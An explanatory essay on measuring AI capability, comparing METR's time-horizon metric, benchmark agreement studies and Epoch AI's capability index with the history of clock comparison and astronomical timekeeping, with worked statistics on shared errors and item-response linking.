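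METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. The people METR times are new to the work, so someone who already knows a project may need much less time.

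The time horizon's unit is human working time. Timings of professionals realise that unit, as star observations did for the old time service, and the task set, with a human time attached to each task, keeps it as the Riefler clocks did. But the Observatory repeated its star observations on every clear night, while METR mostly reuses its recorded times for each new model.

Measuring human working time on new tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. As a result, people have timed few of the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the task set introduced that January, in which only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The other 26 had estimates.

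Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A shared error cancels when horizons are compared, just as a late signal's delay cancelled when a jeweller in San Diego used it to measure a watch's rate. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, so is every horizon, and the ratio between two horizons stays the same.

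An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For instance, METR might have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than typical professionals. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and growth would appear slower than it was. ErnestScribbler needed more data to test for this and asked METR for it.

### How a new set of tasks changed old results

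In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, including the human times of 26. It also changed the software that runs the tests. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, among them these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
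| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new figures generally lie within the old 95% confidence intervals, so individually they are unsurprising. But the trend changed because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old set and 59 times on the new one, a difference of almost two doublings, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

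Most of the change came from the tasks. When METR ran three models on the new set with both the old and the new software, the horizons differed by only one to three minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It judged the new set better and accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated", which metrologists call the measurand.

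Human working time is a weaker reference than the Earth's rotation in this respect. Astronomers could switch to different stars and get the same time, apart from small errors, because the Earth's rotation caused the apparent motion of them all. But two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so an evaluator who switches to different tasks of the same human length may get a different time horizon. To keep its unit steady, METR would need to fix the mixture of tasks as well as their length.

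### Running short of long tasks

The enlarged set soon became too easy for the best models too. It had no tasks over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the choice of statistical method had begun to matter. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting one mistake in the fitting had already lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

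In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the interval runs from about five months of progress below the estimate to more than ten months above it.

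In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, again with a wide interval. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". When a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but give almost no information about how long.

METR published its next update, by Kinniment and colleagues, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people much longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months. METR can therefore measure longer time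 horizons than it could in May, at least on tasks whose answers a program can check.

It also tried tasks that require judgment, where human time is less useful as a scale. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ratings against a bar show improvement but give no unit, which is again the problem Lewis described. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

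Even longer tasks might not solve the problem. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time while the results become less valid, partly because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. A programmer on a week-long project normally asks colleagues questions and finds out halfway through that the goal has changed. A task that leaves these things out is easier to score, but the time people take to complete it is weaker evidence about real work.

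### Does human time predict what is hard for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This rule converts human time into difficulty, as a thermometer maker's rule converts the height of the liquid into temperature. But we can partly test METR's rule, because the pattern of successes and failures across many models shows which tasks are hard for AI without relying on human times.

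Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, ran this test on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They let the relation between human time and AI difficulty follow a flexible rising curve instead of a straight line.

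The straight line is a good approximation for most of the range, and human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall. But the curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

A model can therefore cross that region with little improvement. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is 3 minutes. A successor that does four percentage points better on both has a horizon of 30 minutes. Outside the flat region, a tenfold increase in the horizon requires much more improvement. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, the success rate on tasks at the new horizon would have to rise from about 12% to 50%. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two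 steps look equal on METR's chart.

They also divided the tasks into five groups and used the results on four to predict success on the fifth. Their flexible curves did better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the critique changes the early part of METR's trend more than its latest estimates.

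Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on other kinds of task, human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding video. They cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even for software, the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again among tasks that take several days, and small gains in ability would then raise horizons sharply. The analysis also assumes that METR's tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well, both of which many other critics dispute.

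The most awkward finding for the human-time unit is that a number with no unit can reproduce METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's general ability on the task set and rescaled it to METR's chart. The result matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may in effect be estimating this general ability. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from 2025, had already argued that accuracy on HCAST, a large part of METR's task set, was enough to predict the trend in horizons.

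The human times still give the chart its unit and its rough proportions. But if the published figure mainly follows ability on a particular set of tasks, it depends on that set more than its label in minutes and hours suggests. The measured gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shifted by almost two doublings when only the tasks and the test software changed, which also suggests this dependence.

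## What comparing clocks, or benchmarks, with each other can show

An evaluator who doubts one scale can compare it with others. Observatories compared their clocks every day, so they kept more than they needed to tell the time. In 1924 the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh had three clocks of the best kind: a Riefler, a French clock by Leroy, and the first of a new British type designed by William Shortt, whose main pendulum swings freely except for a small push every 30 seconds. Its director, Sampson (1925), wrote in *On the Cause of Anomalous Determinations of Time* that "this equipment is not redundant." During the year cases leaked, temperature controls failed and clocks stopped, and he could not use a faulty clock to judge the others.

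### Finding the faulty clock

If two clocks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Sampson (1918), in *On the Measurement of Time to the Thousandth of a Second*, called finding the faulty clock "bringing home the guilt". An apparent disagreement can also come from the equipment that records the clocks' signals. A signal from Edinburgh's Riefler clock passed through a toothed wheel, a contact, a relay and an electromagnet before a point pricked a paper tape. The recorded time could shift by 10 milliseconds depending on which of the wheel's 30 teeth sent the signal, and adjusting the relay could shift it by three or four times as much.

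A third clock helps. If A suddenly differs from both B and C, while B and C still agree, A has probably changed. Small everyday irregularities seldom give such a clear answer on any one day, but over many days their variance does. The variance is the average squared departure from the mean. Let A, B and C stand for the irregular part of each clock's daily gain or loss, in milliseconds. If the three are independent, the variance of a difference is the sum of two variances:

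var(A−B) = var(A) + var(B)

var(A−C) = var(A) + var(C)

var(B−C) = var(B) + var(C)

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves twice var(A), so

var(A) = ½[var(A−B) + var(A−C) − var(B−C)]

If the variances of A − B, A − C and B − C are 5, 10 and 13, then var(A) = ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1, var(B) = ½(5 + 13 − 10) = 4 and var(C) = ½(10 + 13 − 5) = 9. Taking square roots, the keeper finds that the clocks typically stray by 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds a day, without needing to observe the stars.

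Greaves and Symms (1943), in *The Short-Period Erratics of Free Pendulum and Quartz Clocks*, made a similar calculation for three Shortt clocks of the Greenwich time service, labelled X, Y and Z. Over five months of 1941, the average day-to-day change in relative rate, ignoring signs, was 8.3 milliseconds between X and Z, 9.9 between X and Y, and 9.7 between Y and Z. They treated X and Z as equally good and estimated 5.9 milliseconds for each and 7.8 for Y. Applying the three-clock formula to the squares of the pairwise averages gives 6.0 for X, 5.7 for Z and 7.8 for Y. Star observations confirmed that Y was also the worst clock over longer periods.

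### Errors that the clocks share

The formula depends on the errors being independent. Suppose something adds the same extra error S to all three clocks. The difference between the first two is then (A + S) − (B + S) = A − B, and S also cancels in the other two differences. If S had a variance of 100, the true variances would be 101, 104 and 109, but the formula would still give 1, 4 and 9. An error that all the instruments share, and that therefore cancels in their differences, is called a common-mode error.

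Clock Z's free pendulum controlled two secondary clocks, which Greaves and Symms compared with each other. The comparison revealed slight irregularities in the secondary clocks, but it could not reveal a change in the pendulum's rate, because both clocks followed the pendulum.

An error that only some of the clocks share can do more harm, because the formula may then attribute it to the wrong clock. Suppose A and B share an error with a variance of 8, and each of the three clocks also has an independent error with a variance of 1. The true variances are 9 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C, so C is by far the best clock. But the variance of A−B is only 2, because the shared error cancels, while the variances of A−C and B−C are both 10. From these the formula gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C, which makes the best clock look like the worst.

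All pendulum clocks depend on gravity, which the Moon and Sun alter by up to about one part in ten million. In 1929 the American financier Alfred Loomis began comparing three Shortt clocks in his private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York, with a quartz oscillator at Bell Telephone Laboratories, 65 km away in Manhattan. A quartz crystal vibrates at a rate set by its stiffness and shape, so a change in gravity hardly affects it. The oscillator's signal came over a dedicated telephone line and turned an arm ten times a second (Agnew 2020, *Time and tide*). Every 30 seconds each pendulum clock triggered a spark that burned a hole in a moving strip of paper, recording the time to a millisecond.

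The astronomers Ernest Brown and Dirk Brouwer took 147 days of hourly differences between one Shortt clock and the quartz, sorted them by the hour of the lunar day, which lasts about 24.8 hours, and averaged each group. This removed most irregularities that did not follow the Moon and left a regular variation, whose twice-daily part had an amplitude of 0.16 milliseconds. They found no clear variation when they compared the pendulum clocks with each other in the same way, because the Moon had affected all three alike.

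Brown and Brouwer seem to have considered the result inconclusive because they were mistaken about how large the effect should be. Agnew recalculated it with modern knowledge of the tides and got 0.18 milliseconds, almost exactly in step with the old data, though a smaller once-daily variation in the records does not fit his calculation. The quartz oscillator made this possible even though the Americans who tested it thought it inferior to the Shortts over long intervals. They thought it unsurpassed over short ones.

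### When the clocks agree and the stars do not

Star observations in Edinburgh in 1924 repeatedly made all three clocks appear to jump together, often by several hundredths of a second, but the differences between the clocks changed smoothly on those dates. Either three clocks of different makes had jumped by the same amount at the same time, or the star observations were wrong. Sampson picked out 17 clear cases and recalculated the times without the measurement of the telescope's level. Fifteen of the jumps vanished, one shrank and one remained, although the new method introduced some smaller faults.

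Radio time signals supported his conclusion. Edinburgh's comparisons with both the American and the German signals had shown the same large deviation, which suggested that the error was at Edinburgh. This deviation also disappeared when he left out the level measurement. He could not explain what was wrong with that measurement, which was a standard part of astronomical practice.

Sampson could rule out a simultaneous jump because his clocks were so different. But Greenwich had two Shortts, and in *Shortt Clocks and the Earth's Rotation*, Jackson (1929) found that both were slowing in almost the same way. After allowing for its steady rate, each fell behind the stars by about 1.8 seconds in the first 100 days and, because the loss grew with the square of the time, by about 24 seconds in a year. On its own, this agreement might have suggested that the Earth was turning faster.

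Brouwer recounts in *The Accurate Measurement of Time* (1951) that the astronomer Simon Newcomb had concluded from the Moon's motion in 1906 that the length of any one day could not have changed by as much as a thousandth of a second. The rate of one of the Greenwich clocks had changed by 0.27 seconds a day in two years, far too much for a change in the length of the day to explain, so the clocks must have been changing together. Both had invar rods and weights of the same lead alloy, but Jackson could not identify the cause. He thought conclusions drawn from such clocks over several years would be "somewhat unconvincing" until someone did.

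Astronomers already had some evidence that the Earth's rotation was not steady. In 1693 Edmond Halley compared ancient eclipses with observations of his own time and found that the Moon seemed to be speeding up. Gravitational theory later explained part of this, and the rest is consistent with the Earth's rotation gradually slowing, mainly because of tidal friction in shallow seas. But by Brouwer's figures, a year of lunar observations gave the time only to about 0.1 seconds, too coarse to show changes within the year.

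Clocks finally revealed those changes in the 1930s. Nicolas Stoyko in Paris, and separately Adolf Scheibe and Udo Adelsberger in Berlin, found that the Earth turns slightly slower at some seasons than at others. This changes the length of a day by only about a millisecond, but an extra millisecond a day adds up to 0.03 seconds over 30 days. Similar pendulum clocks might have shared a seasonal fault, but Scheibe and Adelsberger used quartz clocks, which made that explanation much less plausible. The comparison had found a fault in the Earth's rotation, the reference used to check the clocks. *Variations in Rotation of the Earth* describes later work at the US Naval Observatory, which used the Moon, quartz clocks and atomic clocks to study the seasonal, tidal and irregular changes.

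### Averaging many observatories

Radio made it possible to compare observatories as well as clocks, and the observatories' times differed by more than expected. The international response was the Bureau International de l'Heure, at the Paris Observatory. According to Agnew, it used timekeeping at several observatories to calculate corrections to different countries' time signals after they had been broadcast.

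An average of observatories is an imperfect standard because it includes each observatory's error. Sampson (1922) compared Edinburgh, Greenwich and Paris with the mean of the three for 1914 to 1919, then added Washington and a German observatory for the next two years. Suppose one of three observatories is 0.09 seconds slow and the other two are right. The mean is then 0.03 seconds slow, so the slow observatory appears only 0.06 seconds slow and the other two appear 0.03 seconds fast. With five observatories, the slow one would appear 0.072 seconds slow and the other four only 0.018 seconds fast.

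More clocks therefore make it easier to find the faulty one, and they also reduce independent errors. In 1938 Greenwich gave up having a single standard clock and used the mean of many, including some kept elsewhere, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. But an average doesn't remove what the clocks have in common. If each of N clocks has an independent error with variance e² and all share an error with variance s², the variance of their mean is

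s² + e²/N

If each clock has an independent error of typically 3 milliseconds and all the clocks share an error of 2 milliseconds, one clock is typically wrong by 3.6 milliseconds, the mean of nine by 2.2, and the mean of ninety by 2.0.

### How far benchmarks agree

Suppose five reasoning benchmarks all rank a new model above an old one. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single result only to the extent that their errors are independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are. The models have learned from much the same text, which may include leaked test answers. The benchmarks may all use multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator may run them all through the same harness. A model that had become better at the multiple-choice format, but not at reasoning, could then improve on all five.

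Benchmarks are also harder to compare than clocks. All clocks are meant to show the same time, so any difference between them is an error. But two reasoning benchmarks may give different results because their makers mean different things by "reasoning".

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to test aspects of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers gave the same label to benchmarks that claimed to measure much the same concept. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. They set aside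 four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which the answer format had distorted the results, leaving 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with one another. However, reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, so the rankings gave little sign that the two labels stood for different abilities. Safety benchmarks often agreed poorly. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several properties that need not be correlated. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

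They also found a benchmark equivalent of a shared pendulum in the way benchmarks are scored. They sorted 3 groups of benchmarks (reasoning, comprehension and refusal) into multiple-choice tests, free answers matched against a key, and free answers judged by another AI model. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with an AI judge and all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement. Similarly, a bias benchmark's rankings for racial bias were closer to its own rankings for gender bias than to another benchmark's rankings for racial bias.

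Sometimes a benchmark seems to measure the wrong concept. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A model may choose John because of bias or poor reasoning, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Developers of commercial models often report no other bias benchmark, so apparent progress on bias may be progress in reasoning.

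The harness also affected the results. For 14 of the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues could compare their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large collection of results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the four that they then excluded because of answer formatting. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new study's did not, which probably explains the difference. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these averages are very rough.

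The strong agreement among capability benchmarks may therefore reflect either one general ability or a shared error, since both would produce a high correlation. Desai and colleagues note that they did not separate out general ability. If two multiple-choice exams agree and a third test, in which models carry out practical work, ranks the models differently, the three-clock formula would attribute the error to the third test, even though it might be the only one without the shared error.

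Adding more models does not solve this, and the models are not independent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified or merged versions of a few originals. Treating them as separate evidence makes the results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues tried six ways of explaining the answers by underlying abilities, and in all six, some questions still tended to be answered correctly by the same models more often than those abilities could explain. Who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation that affected rankings, more than the model's architecture did. That figure combines many things, including differences in training and documentation, so it does not show that the submitters caused the variation.

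### What would serve as the quartz clock?

Loomis's oscillator was useful because gravity hardly affected it. A counterpart for AI would be a measure that depends on capability but not on the multiple-choice format, the automatic scoring or anything else the benchmarks share. METR's time horizon only partly qualifies because, as in many other benchmarks, the model attempts prepared tasks through a harness and a program usually checks the result.

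A field trial would differ more from existing benchmarks. An employer could randomly assign staff to use an older or a newer model version for their ordinary work, and count how much of that work customers accept. The trial would have no answer key to leak and no set of questions to practise on, but it would have serious errors because staff differ in skill, learn as they go and may choose easier jobs. It would also measure the performance of people and model together, rather than the model's ability alone. It would be a slow and imprecise way to score models routinely, but it might still expose an error that every benchmark shares. The quartz oscillator exposed the Moon's effect on pendulum clocks in this way, although it was not the best clock over long periods.

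If evaluators found a gap between the trial and the benchmarks, they would still have to find its cause. Brown and Brouwer could connect the gap they found with the Moon because they sorted the data by lunar hour. Evaluators could likewise sort benchmarks by the suspected cause. If the benchmarks showed a larger gain than the trial, and the excess came mostly from multiple-choice tests, evaluators would first suspect the format. If it came mostly from tests whose answers had long been public, leaks would be a more likely cause. Evaluators would still lack a theory, like the one Agnew used, that predicts how large the effect should be.

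## Joining old and new AI tests on one scale

To compare two benchmarks, an evaluator needs models tested on both, but models from different years often have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning.

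Linking places scores from different tests on one scale by means of shared tasks or shared test-takers. For example, if some models have taken tests A and B, and others have taken B and C, an evaluator can put all three tests and all the models on one scale. This chain of comparisons is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to the chain that connected observations of the stars to a watch in Washington.

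### How examiners compare two years' pupils

School examiners can't set the same exam every year, because pupils would learn the questions. But they can repeat a few questions, known as anchors. Suppose the 2025 and 2026 exams each have 40 questions, ten of them the same, and the average pupil gets 30 right in both years. On the anchors, the average falls from seven to six, so on the other 30 questions it rises from 23 to 24. Since the 2026 pupils do worse on the anchors, their other questions must be easier, and pupils' performance has declined even though the average total is the same.

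Item response theory turns this reasoning into numbers. Its simplest form, the one-parameter model, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here P is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty share one scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The formula can also be written as

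ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of success and failure. When two people attempt the same question, subtracting their log-odds cancels b and leaves the difference in their abilities. When one person attempts two questions, the same subtraction cancels θ and leaves the difference in difficulty. We can therefore put two groups of people on one scale if they share some questions, or two tests if some people take both.

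*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) explains that examiners also link tests for different school grades so they can follow children's progress over several years. This is closer to the problem in AI, because each new benchmark is usually harder than the last.

### Three models that took both tests

Benchmarks rarely share questions, so AI evaluators usually link them through models that have taken both. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, have taken an old test and a new one. This example uses invented figures and treats each test as a single question of average difficulty.

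| Model | Old test | Log-odds | New test | Log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 1.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 82% | 1.5 | 34% | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| R | 88% | 2.0 | 55% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If the evaluator sets the old test's difficulty to 0, the new test's difficulty is the average difference, 2.0. Suppose an early model took only the old test and scored 38%, and a recent model took only the new test and scored 82%. The early model's log-odds are −0.5, so its ability is −0.5. The recent model's log-odds are 1.5, so its ability is 1.5 above the new test's difficulty, or 3.5. The two models are 4.0 units apart, although they never took the same test. The formula predicts that the recent model would score 97% on the old test and the early one about 8% on the new test.

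The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error of their average is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12. The recent model would have scored 3.7 with Q as the only link and 3.3 with R as the only link.

The estimate is also uncertain because the recent model is stronger than all three models that link the tests. The log-odds of P and R differ by 1.0 on the old test and by 1.2 on the new one. The wider gap may be due to chance, or the new test may separate models more sharply. If it does, the best-fitting line through the three points puts the recent model at about 3.2 instead of 3.5. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

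### Linking 38 benchmarks at once

Ho and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, applied this idea to a large collection of published results. They gave each model m one capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope of the benchmark's curve determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is low when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Near the top and bottom of the curve, even large differences in capability barely change the score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives an example near the top. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, but between 35% and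 94% on tasks that required writing logical proofs.

The data came from Epoch AI's own tests and from outside sources such as developers' reports and public leaderboards. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores. It estimated 253 numbers, with about five scores for each.

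The program did not use models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them, but the capabilities it estimated still rose steadily over time. Among models that were the best available at release, they rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The original GPT-4 is at 1.60.

Ho and colleagues also compared their results with METR's time horizons. Their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, while the 18 single benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. In their fitted formula, a year's progress multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. This agreement is encouraging, but METR's tasks and the benchmarks may share errors, for the same reasons that agreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret.

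They then used the scale to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The estimate depends on how much capability rises with computing power, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's LLaMA models.

A long series of scores should also show whether progress is speeding up. In the best fit to the real data, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

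They tested the main trend by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Requiring less overlap between benchmarks produced more outliers but similar overall results. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made more difference, lowering the rate to 0.42. Progress may have been slower in those years, or the early links between benchmarks may be too weak to show the true rate.

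### Choosing the zero and the unit

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on this scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using other benchmarks instead changed the results only slightly.

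The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public version of the scale, uses two models instead. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as a thermometer maker marks freezing and boiling water. In the paper's results, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. Converting the paper's scale with that version and GPT-5 gives

index = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

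One of the paper's units then equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 becomes 125, and the trend of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 points a year. The live index uses other data, so its values differ a little. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

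The choice of reference models also affects where the uncertainty appears. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 scores exactly 150.00 with no interval, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed by convention, not because its capability is known more precisely. Any error in placing it shows up in the other models' scores, just as any change in the old platinum kilogram showed up in the measured masses of its copies.

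All the scores are calculated jointly, so adding a new model or benchmark can shift the score of an old model that hasn't been retested. Epoch AI's tables list o3's score as 146.76 in one place and 147.06 in another. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, but anyone using the index for a threshold or forecast should still state the edition. Epoch AI also leaves open the possibility of changing the two reference values.

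In 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainties and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Direct comparisons matter because two models' scores may share some of their error. If both scores could be three points too high for the same reason, their intervals can overlap even when the data clearly show which model is better.

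The new version has its own weakness, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Clipping replaces it with a slightly lower score, and the choice of that score can greatly affect the capability estimate. With a slope of 1, clipping to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

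Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would answer Lewis's complaint about benchmark scores if the data established that the scale was linear, but the linearity depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. One could also stretch the upper part of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data are much stronger evidence for the order of the models than for the relative sizes of the steps between them.

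### Why Anthropic's index is a different scale

Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview's eight-point jump on its own version of the index. The day after publishing the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic renamed this version in the card to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI from the public leaderboard".

The online notes *Epoch AI* describe how the two versions differ. Anthropic's covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the notes conclude that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

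Mythos Preview's score of about 161 on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 166 on the public index. Even if both indexes set the same two models to 130 and 150, they could give every other model different scores, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings between their two fixed points. Both scores are also above 150, where the indexes extrapolate beyond their reference models.

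A weak link between internal benchmarks and public data adds an error that more internal testing can't reduce. Suppose Anthropic runs 300 internal benchmarks on its latest models, and only three older models link those benchmarks to the public data. Anthropic might then be able to estimate the gaps between its latest models to within one point, while an error in the link shifts all their scores up or down by four. It could still use its index to compare these models with each other, since they all share that error. Kaplan compares ECI trends with pretraining loss, a measure that involves no benchmark tasks.

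Anthropic could connect the two indexes properly by publishing its internal scores for many models that also have public scores. Outsiders could then estimate the conversion and its uncertainty without seeing the internal questions.

### How error grows along a chain

Independent errors combine here as they did in the watch test. Suppose an evaluator connects five tests by four links, each with an independent standard error of 0.1 units. The uncertainty in the difficulty of the last test relative to the first is

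u = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.2

Four links therefore produce twice the error of one link, and sixteen would produce four times as much. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.2 units equals more than four months of progress.

If the errors all have the same sign, they add up, and four links give an error of 0.4, or almost nine months. This could easily happen with benchmarks. If developers have had years to tune their models to each old test but little time to prepare for its replacement, the models used to link the two tests will do better on the old one than their general ability warrants. The new test will then seem harder than it is, and models that take only the new test will seem more capable than they are. If this happens at every replacement, the scale will overstate progress by more each time.

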